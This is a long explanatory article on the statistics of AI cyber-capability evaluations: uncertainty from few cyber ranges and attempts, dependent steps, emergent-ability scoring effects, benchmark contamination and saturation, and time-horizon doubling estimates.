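Some researchers do test one task in this depth. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, repeated one task 52 times for each pairing it compared. It scored the quality of the finished work on a continuous scale, which usually gives more information per attempt than pass or fail. Average steps on a range could serve a similar purpose.

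### Recommended practice

Miller mainly recommended printing the number of questions and the standard error beside every score, and calculating before a test the smallest difference it could detect. He also advised comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same set, because some of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. Pairing questions this way doesn't help with a single range, where there is only one task to match.

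Bowyer and colleagues support using error bars but reject the normal approximation for small tests. Their title puts the threshold at "a few hundred" results, although they say that no single number separates safe sample sizes from unsafe ones. Since the better methods take only a few lines of code and perform just as well on large samples, they see no reason to keep using the normal approximation.

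Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running agents several times on each task and reporting both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds on 60% of attempts, its pass@5 is 99% but its pass^5 is only 8%. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that about 54% of the variation in its agents' scores was noise between identical runs, and that five runs per set-up still left wide intervals.

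For a cyber range, a tester could follow most of this advice with one line, such as "6 completions in 10 attempts, 95% Wilson interval 31% to 83%". Readers can calculate the interval themselves if the tester publishes both counts. The interval applies only to the range tested. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts at the same tasks can't reduce the uncertainty about untested tasks.

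## Allowing for the small number of scenarios

In May 2026, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With a thousand more attempts on each range, AISI could measure those two success rates almost exactly, but it still wouldn't know how the model would do on a third network with different machines and weaknesses. Real attackers face only networks that AISI hasn't simulated.

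### The two-level formula

Statisticians deal with this problem by treating the scenarios themselves as a sample. Miller supposes that a test's questions come at random from a much larger population of possible questions, and that the tester wants the average score over that whole population. The same reasoning works for cyber ranges. A model's average over K scenarios, with n attempts at each, can be wrong because the scenarios were easier or harder than usual, or because the model had good or bad luck on its attempts. The squared standard error is the sum of the two:

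SE² = (variance between scenarios)/K + (average variance within a scenario)/(K × n)

The variance between scenarios measures how much the model's true success rate differs from one scenario to the next. The variance within a scenario is p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that scenario. Only the second term contains n, so extra attempts shrink it but not the first.

The newer checkpoint's average over the two ranges was 45%. Suppose its true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 between scenarios, which is a variance of 0.09. The average variance within a scenario is then 0.45 × 0.55 − 0.09, or 0.1575. For two ranges with ten attempts each,

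SE² = 0.09/2 + 0.1575/20 ≈ 0.053

and the standard error is about 0.23, or 23 percentage points. The table gives the result for other ways of running the test.

| Ranges | Attempts per range | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.11 |

Spreading the same twenty runs over twenty ranges halves the standard error, to 0.11, while running each range a hundred times as often barely reduces it. Pooling the results as nine completions in twenty independent attempts also gives 0.11, but that figure is right only if each attempt used a different range. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason.

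Miller gives an example in which the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Making two attempts at each question instead of one then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and making six cuts it by five-ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Some cyber tests have many scenarios. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a bug and the patch that fixed it, and has to build a working attack on the unpatched version. Mythos Preview ran its own code on the target for 18 of the 41 bugs (44%). This is almost the same as the newer checkpoint's average on AISI's ranges, but the standard error is only about 8 percentage points. The estimate applies only to V8 bugs, though, because all 41 are in that one program.

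### How much scenarios differ

The example assumes a standard deviation of 0.3. This is plausible, since the standard deviation would be 0.29 in Miller's example and comes to 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra's results on the 50 computer-operation tasks in *cua-speedrun*. But neither involves cyber ranges.

AISI's two ranges are too few to give a better estimate of the standard deviation between ranges. The model completed one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten, which is close enough that the ranges might be equally hard for it, and the standard deviation would then be zero. The usual 95% interval calculated from two values also has an upper limit far above 0.5, the largest standard deviation that success rates can have. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for two ranges with ten attempts each would be 0.13, and with 0.4 it would be 0.29. For twenty ranges with one attempt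 each, the standard error is 0.11 whatever the standard deviation between ranges, because the variance between ranges and the variance between attempts on the same range always add up to 0.45 × 0.55.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of scenario matters a lot in cyber tests. In ExploitBench, several of the publicly available models made progress on bugs involving WebAssembly (a format for running compiled programs in a browser). None of them got beyond triggering the bug when it was in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code as it runs. A suite with only compiler bugs would have made those models look much weaker.

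The formula also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample, but designers don't choose cyber ranges at random. They build what they have the time and knowledge to build. Twenty ranges without active defenders would give a precise estimate of how well a model attacks such networks, but the standard error would not reflect how results might differ on networks with active defenders.

### Whether to add attempts or ranges

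None of this means that ten attempts per range are wasteful. For a fixed budget, the number of attempts per range that gives the smallest standard error is

n = √[(cost of a range / cost of an attempt) × (variance within / variance between)]

If a range costs $200,000 to build and the tester uses it for ten models, each model's share is $20,000. With attempts at $85 each and the variances from the example, the best choice is about 20 attempts per range, so AISI's ten attempts are, if anything, a little low. Because ranges cost so much more than attempts, a sensible tester builds few ranges, runs each one many times, and accepts a large standard error.

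Having few ranges affects a comparison between two models less if both attempt the same ones, because part of the variation in difficulty cancels out, as in Miller's question-by-question comparisons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizons. If the same correlation held for cyber ranges, the standard error of the difference between two models in the example would be 0.20 if both attempted the same two ranges and 0.33 if each had its own pair. "Model B is better than model A" is therefore a safer conclusion from two ranges than "model B can complete about half of such attacks", although a standard error of 20 percentage points is still large.

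### The hierarchical bootstrap

For larger suites, testers often estimate both kinds of uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, as AISI did in May 2026 for the uncertainty bands around its time horizons. The analyst first draws tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original. Some tasks may appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then draws from the model's recorded attempts at each listed task in the same way and recalculates the result. AISI repeated this procedure 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated results is the 95% interval. Resampling only the attempts would miss the uncertainty that comes from having a limited set of tasks.

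Kwa and colleagues added a third level by grouping similar tasks into families, then resampling families, then tasks, then attempts. They weighted each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts three times as much as a single task instead of nine times. METR's later suite has 228 tasks but only 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that tasks in the same family behave alike. The paper calls treating every attempt as independent "certainly wrong", but says METR's estimated success rates may still be right.

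The bootstrap works badly when there are few tasks. Applied to the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's two ranges, it would draw The Last Ones twice in a quarter of the resamples, Cooling Tower twice in another quarter, and one of each in the rest. The standard error is 0.15 and the 95% interval is 15% to 75%. That interval is narrower than the earlier assumption of 0.3 would justify, because the bootstrap can only draw ranges already in the suite, so it never draws one that the model always fails. With K scenarios, it captures on average only (K − 1)/K of the variance between them, which is half for two scenarios and 95% for twenty.

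This problem also arises outside cyber testing. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses METR's data by resampling whole families. In the older of METR's two data releases, some models have as few as five families, and a bootstrap over five families understates the variance between them by about a fifth.

A different error arises when one team writes every task in a suite. Suppose the team tends to leave passwords in text files. A model that is good at finding such files will do well on all the tasks. Every resample will consist of tasks that reflect the same habit, so the interval won't widen to allow for it. More tasks from the same team wouldn't help either, so the tester would need tasks from someone else.

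Miller suggests a simpler correction, clustered standard errors, which allow for similar results among questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. But the correction needs many groups to be reliable. For the two ranges, it gives a standard error of 0.11, no larger than the one from pooling all twenty attempts.

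When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, the only method that gave correct intervals was a Bayesian model that included the grouping. It has one prior for the overall success rate and another for how much the groups differ. With two ranges, the second prior largely determines the answer, so the analyst is again assuming the spread between scenarios. At that prior's average value, an AI model with an overall success rate of 45% would have success rates that vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.35, slightly more than the 0.3 in the example.

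### Why 32 steps are not 32 observations

The Last Ones has 32 steps, so ten attempts at it produce 320 step results, but these can't make up for the small number of ranges because they aren't independent. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22, for totals of 160 and 220 out of 320. A standard test that wrongly treated the step results as independent would give a p-value of about one in a million.

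The steps in a scenario are not independent, because they come in order. A model that can't complete step 17 of 32 never reaches the later steps, so a single failure lowers its score by sixteen steps.

Suppose a model passes every step except step 17, which it passes half the time. Each attempt completes either 16 steps or all 32. The average is 24, and the standard deviation between attempts is 8. If the steps were independent with the same average, the standard deviation would be only 2.4. A reader who treated the steps as independent would calculate an interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

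The Mythos Preview result may have come about in a similar way. The first checkpoint's three completed attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. About four-fifths of the newer model's gain came from the three completed attempts. Either one improved skill at one difficult point or a general improvement could explain this. A reader would need to know where each attempt stopped to tell which.

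Different models also tend to get stuck in the same place. Lee and Brumley divided an attack on V8 into five tiers, each of which makes the next possible. The eight publicly available models they tested could usually reach the faulty code, and often made the program crash. Only GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a bug can do, and it did so on only one of the 41 bugs. If eight models all stop at the same barrier, their scores are not eight separate measurements of how well models handle the later steps.

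*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper by AISI's own researchers, examined whether newer models solve more tasks or just solve the same ones more reliably. It counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. The analysis covered 71 CTFs but left out The Last Ones because it was a single task.

Testers can make a range more informative by publishing how many attempts reached each step and how many passed it. They could also start some attempts partway through, so that one hard step doesn't keep them from measuring performance on the later ones. Offering several routes to the goal also helps, because an attempt that gets stuck on one route can try another. Irregular plans its scenarios as attack trees, which are diagrams of the different paths an attacker could take and what each step requires. Its most demanding tests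 allow several of those paths.

### What Cooling Tower measured

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint's failure at Cooling Tower revealed little about its skill with industrial systems because, as AISI pointed out, the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. Attempts that stop there don't test the industrial part, however many the tester makes. The failure mostly added evidence about the skills that The Last Ones already tested.

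The newer checkpoint's three completions were the first evidence from AISI's ranges that a model could carry out an attack on an industrial system from start to finish, but all three came from one simulated plant. The other seven attempts may have failed in the IT sections, in the industrial section, or some in each, so the 30% completion rate can't be taken as the model's success rate at attacking industrial equipment. If all seven had stopped in the IT sections, the model would have succeeded in all three of its attempts at the industrial section.

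### Leaked solutions and recent vulnerabilities

A fixed suite may become easier over time for reasons unrelated to general hacking ability, most obviously when a solution leaks. Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench's code and target systems, along with full records of the public models' attempts. This lets other researchers check the results, but developers may also train later models on those records, deliberately or not.

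OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's ExploitBench score as 100%. To check for contamination, OpenAI also built an internal version of the benchmark using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. According to Penligent, a security software vendor, this version contains 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. A review of the announcement by the IT company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, gives OpenAI's results for both versions.

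| Model | Original ExploitBench | June to August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% |

With only 20 vulnerabilities, Astra's 39% has a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 60%, so chance can't explain the drop from 100%. Memory of the older bugs may explain it, or the new bugs may be harder to exploit, perhaps because V8's developers have strengthened its defences since. A fairer check would include a model whose training ended before any of the bugs in either version became public. If that model also did much worse on the new version, the new bugs would be harder and memory would explain less of the drop.

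Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol on both versions, by 21.5 percentage points on the original and 27.5 on the new one, where it scored more than three times as high. Contamination may have inflated both models' scores, but it doesn't seem to account for Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. noze adds that Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test, which it could not have learned about from published reports.

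Kwa and colleagues made a similar check for software tasks, but the result was less clear because it depended on which humans they compared the models with. They tested models on a small set of METR's internal coding jobs that had never been public. The models did worse than METR would have predicted from its own staff's times, but about as well as predicted from the times of outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer.

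### Training and tuning for a known suite

A suite can lose value even if no solution leaks. A developer can train a model on thousands of exercises that resemble the test, and the model may then improve more on the test than on real networks, which is hard for outsiders to prove. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 23 CTFs as saturated. The exercises came from public code collections and had already been used in earlier research, so models may have trained on them or on similar ones. But they range only from very easy to medium difficulty, so models may simply have become skilled enough to solve them without such training.

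Scaffolds can also be fitted too closely to a known range. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that a good match between scaffold and model could change results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where agents attack and defend at the same time. A tester who tries several scaffolds on a range and reports the best one will therefore get a higher score, but part of the gain will be luck. If five scaffolds all have a true success rate of 30% and the tester makes ten attempts with each, the best of the five will score 47% on average. The tester can remove this bias by choosing the scaffold on one range and reporting its score on another, but a tester with two ranges would then have only one left to report.

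Private suites such as AISI's and Irregular's are better protected against leaked solutions, but scaffolds can still be tuned to them because the people who adjust the scaffold usually know the ranges. Secrecy also depends on the developers. A tester normally runs a closed model on its developer's servers, so the developer may receive a record of the whole attempt, and the tester has to trust the developer not to train on it.

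## Checking whether the scoring makes gradual progress look sudden

A model completes The Last Ones only if it gets through all 32 steps. A modest improvement in how reliably it handles each step can therefore raise the completion rate sharply and look like a sudden jump in capability.

### Small gains over 32 steps

Suppose a model completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, and an attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of completing all 32 steps of the range is then p^32, and the average number of steps completed is p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p).

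| Success rate per step | Completion rate | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18.2 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 24.8 |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% halves the failure rate per step but barely changes the completion rate. A model at 90% would still have a 70% chance of completing none of ten attempts. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98.4% triples the completion rate. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints' true completion rates were 30% and 60%, their success rates per step would differ by only about two percentage points, but that difference matters a lot on a long task because it cuts the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%.

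The same model can be fitted to the results AISI published in April. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with no completions, and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 with three. Over ten attempts, Opus 4.6 passed about 160 steps and failed at ten, a success rate of 160/170, or 94.1%, per step. Mythos Preview passed about 220 and failed at seven, a rate of 220/227, or 96.9%. These rates predict that 14% and 37% of attempts would be completed, and zero and three completions in ten attempts could easily occur by chance at those rates. Failing about half as often at each step would therefore be enough to produce Mythos Preview's results, without a sudden new ability.

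The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure than the number of full completions, but it can also make gradual progress look faster. In the table, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% adds 4.7 steps to the average, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 6.6.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already debated this effect in language models generally. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these abilities only seemed to appear suddenly because of the choice of score.

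"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" assumes that a model's chance p of getting a single token right rises smoothly with the model's size. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the score is roughly p^L, the same formula as for the cyber range. If the tester counts the wrong tokens instead, the expected number is L(1 − p), which falls smoothly as the model improves.

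Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. When only exact answers counted, larger models seemed to suddenly gain the ability to add four-digit numbers. When the same answers were rescored by how many corrections each needed, the improvement was gradual. They also gave the models more questions and found that even the smallest did better than chance on exact answers. The earlier scores were near zero partly because the models had been asked too few questions, and ten attempts at a range carry the same risk.

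They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and a rule that gave full credit if the model rated the correct option most likely and none otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also created an "emergent" ability in networks that reconstruct images, by counting only the images whose error fell below a cutoff. They acknowledged that errors on different tokens aren't independent, and they did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

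Critics answered that smooth scores can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the example of the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth (lower is better). On questions with four options, a model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The score halves, although neither model is any better at picking the right answer. The paper argues that some abilities do appear at a tipping point, once a model is good enough at predicting text, and that these tipping points remain even with continuous scores. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise finds that jumps remain under alternative scores in several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation.

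In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation that partly agrees with both sides. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned the general method and those that had mostly failed. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error, but the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump, and with another seed the jump might come at a different size or not at all.

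Training a frontier model many times would be far too expensive, so nobody can easily check whether Mythos Preview's scores were typical of its training method or a lucky result. A lucky result would still be a real jump in ability, but it would be weak evidence of how the next model will perform.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that threshold effects exist but finds that very large jumps are rare, especially when researchers test models at closely spaced amounts of computing power. Most cyber evaluations can't make such a strict comparison, because AISI tests whatever products companies release, and these differ in training method as well as size.

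### When completion is the right measure

Completion may still be the outcome that matters. An attacker who stalls at step 31 of The Last Ones hasn't taken over the network, so a defender may reasonably care only about the completion rate. If that rate rises from almost nothing to 30%, the danger has grown quickly even if the underlying skills grew slowly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that whether a jump is an illusion depends on both what counts as mastering the task and the mathematical form of the score.

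However, a half-finished intrusion can still be useful to an attacker, who might sell stolen passwords or have a human finish the job. The completion rate therefore understates the danger from a model that usually gets halfway.

Step counts are also more useful for prediction. Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed The Last Ones, so completion counts showed no progress. But Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which under the simple model implied that it would complete the range about once in seven attempts. A reader who had done that calculation would not have been very surprised when the next model completed it.

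### Where the simple model goes wrong

Real attacks don't consist of 32 independent steps of equal difficulty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula as only a baseline, because an agent can recover from an error and success at one step can affect the chances of success at others.

Retrying after a failure can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose a model succeeds half the time whenever it tries a step, and has enough tokens for four tries at each. It gets through 1 − 0.5^4, or 93.8%, of the steps it reaches. A fifth try raises that to 96.9%, and raises the chance of completing every step from 13% to 36%. Those completion rates are close to the estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, respectively. A model that wasted fewer tokens, and so had enough for one more try per step, might show the whole improvement without having learned anything new about hacking.

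Extra tries help only if the model does something different each time. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs, they found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 2,518 recorded runs in which agents still often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

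Steps can also succeed or fail together. Suppose half of a model's attempts begin with a good plan and succeed at 99% of steps, while the other half begin with a poor plan and succeed at 91%. The average per step is 95%, but the completion rate is 39%, twice what the simple formula gives.

Uneven difficulty can produce a true threshold. Suppose a model passes 31 steps 99% of the time but can't do the one remaining step, so it never completes the range. If a later model passes that step 41% of the time, it will complete the range in 30% of attempts. The completion rate rises in direct proportion to success at the blocking step, so small gains don't multiply. A sudden rise in completions would then mean a sudden rise in the skill that step requires, unless the step itself consists of many smaller actions.

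Some evidence suggests that the steps are not equally hard. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an openly available set of cyber ranges, reports that current systems struggle with long chains of actions after the initial break-in. The averages on The Last Ones also suggest uneven difficulty. If all steps were equally hard, more attempts would fail early than late, because every attempt faces the early steps and only some reach the later ones. At the success rates estimated above, the seventeen failed attempts by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would then have averaged about 12 steps, but they averaged about 17. One or more hard steps in the middle of the range could explain the difference, and so could attempts that ran out of tokens while still making progress.

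### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the record of individual attempts.

| Why the newer model does better | Where the older model's attempts stop | What changes in the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| It is slightly better at every step | All along the range | Pass rates rise a little everywhere |
| It can pass a blocking step | Mostly at one step | The pass rate at that step rises sharply |
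| It recovers better from errors | All along the range | It makes as many errors but corrects more of them |
| It uses fewer tokens | Wherever the budget runs out | Each step takes fewer tokens |

Even ten failed attempts could reveal a blocking step. If all steps were equally hard for a model like Opus 4.6, the chance that five or more of the ten stopped at the same step would be about one in a thousand.

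Even if many attempts end at the same step, that doesn't show why the model stopped there. In AISI's July 2026 tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI said its data couldn't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A tester could find out by starting new attempts just before step 12. A model that lacked the skill would still fail, while one that had lost track of its plan would have a good chance of succeeding.

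Repeated attempts at many short tasks can provide similar evidence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models could solve more of AISI's CTFs and solved them more reliably, and both gains were largest on the harder tasks. But the paper counts a task as solvable if a model succeeds in at least two of five attempts, and this rule is itself a threshold. A model with a 20% success rate on a task would meet it 26% of the time, and one with a 60% rate would meet it 91% of the time.

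Success rates on tasks of different lengths are less informative than they look. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents might have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Later analyses, including one by Ord, found that the risk seemed to fall as a task went on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern by itself. If half the tasks have a 1% chance of failure per step and half have 10%, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. By step 32, almost all the attempts that haven't failed are on easy tasks, so the average is 1.4%, although the risk on each task hasn't changed.

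The paper then uses repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two effects. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results for five leading models are evidence against a falling risk if several assumptions hold, which can't be checked from the data. In the newer release, the conclusion depends on how METR obtained the human times. Settling the question would require experiments that vary the length of the same task.

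### Saturation and flawed tasks

Near the top of a test, scoring instead makes unequal models look equal. A model that solves 95% of tasks fails five times as often as one that solves 99%. On CyBench, which has 40 tasks, they would solve about 38 and 39.6 on average, a gap that chance could easily hide. The security company XBOW reports the odds of success on its own web-attack benchmark. As odds, 95% is 19 to 1 and 99% is 99 to 1, so the gap remains visible, but measuring such odds accurately takes many tasks.

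Generous scoring makes a test saturate sooner. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench tests whether models can exploit 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), and counts a contract as exploited if any of eight attempts succeeds. Mythos Preview scored 100%. A model with a 60% chance per attempt on every contract would score 99.9%, almost the same as a model that never fails.

Saturation and the confusion between checkpoints helped make GPT-5.5 look as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the April checkpoint was much better at developing exploits, but the gap became clear only on two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which still had room for higher scores.

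A test can be saturated well below 100% if some of its tasks are impossible or badly specified. ExploitGym contains 898 real vulnerabilities, and models must use each one to run their own code. Its developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow this, so Epoch AI set the maximum at 65%. A model that exploited 52% of the full set would then have a corrected score of 80%. Since the true maximum is uncertain, the corrected score could be from 74% to 87%. Epoch AI found that its overall results didn't depend much on the exact maximum.

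Scores on CyberGym, where models try to crash programs using 1,507 known vulnerabilities, are harder to correct. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague and set the maximum score at 95%, but suspected this was still too high. The instructions don't make clear that a model must use the vulnerability described, so it may lose credit for crashing the program in another way. When any crash counts, the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. Some of the differences in the official scores may therefore reflect how models interpret the instructions.

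Replacing a saturated test can make gradual progress look sudden. If models have been improving for a year while all scoring near 100%, a harder test will show the whole year's improvement at once. Testers can avoid this by running several older models on the new test too. Harder tests may also saturate quickly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, less than three months after Epoch AI had used that benchmark to tell Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 apart.

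## Measuring the trend in task length

Because tests saturate, analysts who track progress over several years need a unit that applies across different sets of tasks. Kwa and colleagues proposed using the time a skilled human needs to complete a task, which is the basis of the time horizon. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, has applied their method to a collection of hacking benchmarks, and AISI has applied it to its narrow cyber suite.

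### From human times to a doubling time

The tester first assigns each task a length, which is the time a human needs to complete it. METR pays people to attempt many of its tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for two people, the square root of the product of their times), so that one very slow person doesn't distort the result. If nobody attempted a task or nobody finished it, a researcher estimates its length.

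A model's horizon depends on which humans it is compared with. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used results from *Cyber Apocalypse*, a CTF competition with many human teams, to show that a model's horizon changes with the share of top teams counted as experts. If the chosen experts work twice as fast on every task, every model's horizon halves. The doubling time stays the same because the ratios between models' horizons don't change.

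Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times in METR's tests, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Tasks with a continuous score need a cut-off. For a group of machine-learning tasks rated at eight hours, Kwa and colleagues set the cut-off at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, so the tester fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives a formula that is equivalent to

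p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a human t minutes. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and β that make the observed results most probable, by maximising the sum over all tasks of

w × [S × ln(p) + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

where S is the model's observed success rate on the task and w is the task's weight. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

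horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different 80% horizons if their slopes differ. The table shows three models that all have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

| Slope β | 80% horizon | Success rate on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 minutes | 30% |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes on METR's original suite, which corresponds to a slope of about 1.

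A model with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes tends to solve about four in five 15-minute tasks every time and the rest never, rather than having an 80% chance on each. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same result in 83% of METR's pairings of a model with a task. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with success rates that depended only on the model and the task's length. The same paper cites an analysis by Moss (2026), in which the 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten depending on whether it referred to a typical task of a given length or to the average over easy and hard ones.

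Finally, the analyst plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(horizon) = a + (months since the start)/D

Suppose the best models at months 0, 6 and 12 have horizons of 10, 20 and 60 minutes. The fitted doubling time is 4.6 months. If the last horizon were 40 minutes instead, the doubling time would be 6 months. With few models, the trend can depend heavily on the newest one, whose horizon is often the hardest to measure.

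### AISI's cyber series

AISI fits its curve to the most capable models at each point in time. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026 its estimated doubling time for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before they answer) first appeared. Horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the November pace and 5.9-fold at the February pace.

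To see whether one unusual model produced the result, AISI left out each model in turn and refitted the curve. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold a year. This range is useful evidence that no single model drives the trend, but it isn't a confidence interval, because every fit uses the same tasks and human times, and an error in either would affect them all. The November estimate used fewer models than the February one, so some of the apparent acceleration may be noise in the earlier figure.

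AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. METR's data give an idea of how wrong such estimates can be. When METR compared its own estimates with the times of people who later completed the tasks, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. A factor of four is two doublings, or more than nine months of progress at AISI's February rate. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but may not over a few long ones.

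### What the 2.5-million-token cap does

AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt keeps its results comparable over time and success rates low enough to calculate a horizon. At the per-token price of a full-length range run with Opus 4.6, that many tokens would cost about $2. A real attacker would probably spend more on a valuable target.

The token budget has a large effect on the horizon. Lyptus Research found that the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months of new models at Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months. If a series gave later models larger budgets, a reader couldn't separate the effect of the budget from improvement in the models.

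AISI found that a low token budget makes a model's horizon look too short, and recent models gain the most from extra tokens. The capped series, which measures what models can do with a small, constant budget, therefore probably understates how fast horizons have grown for someone who can pay for long attempts.

### The six longest tasks

Only six tasks in AISI's suite take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. So the upper error bars for both models on AISI's chart are very large.

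An analyst can estimate an 80% horizon only if success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a model never fails, a larger h always fits the results better, so the best estimate is infinite. If it fails a few short tasks and solves all the long ones, its success rate seems to rise with length. The best-fitting slope is then zero or negative, and the formula gives no sensible horizon.

GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one long task, the sixth, but these failures do little to limit the upper end of its interval. In a large suite, a hierarchical bootstrap like AISI's leaves any given task out of about 37% of the task lists it draws, and in the lists without the sixth task, GPT-5.5 has no failures on long tasks. It also solved that task every time without the token cap, so its failures there reflect the cap rather than the limit of its hacking ability.

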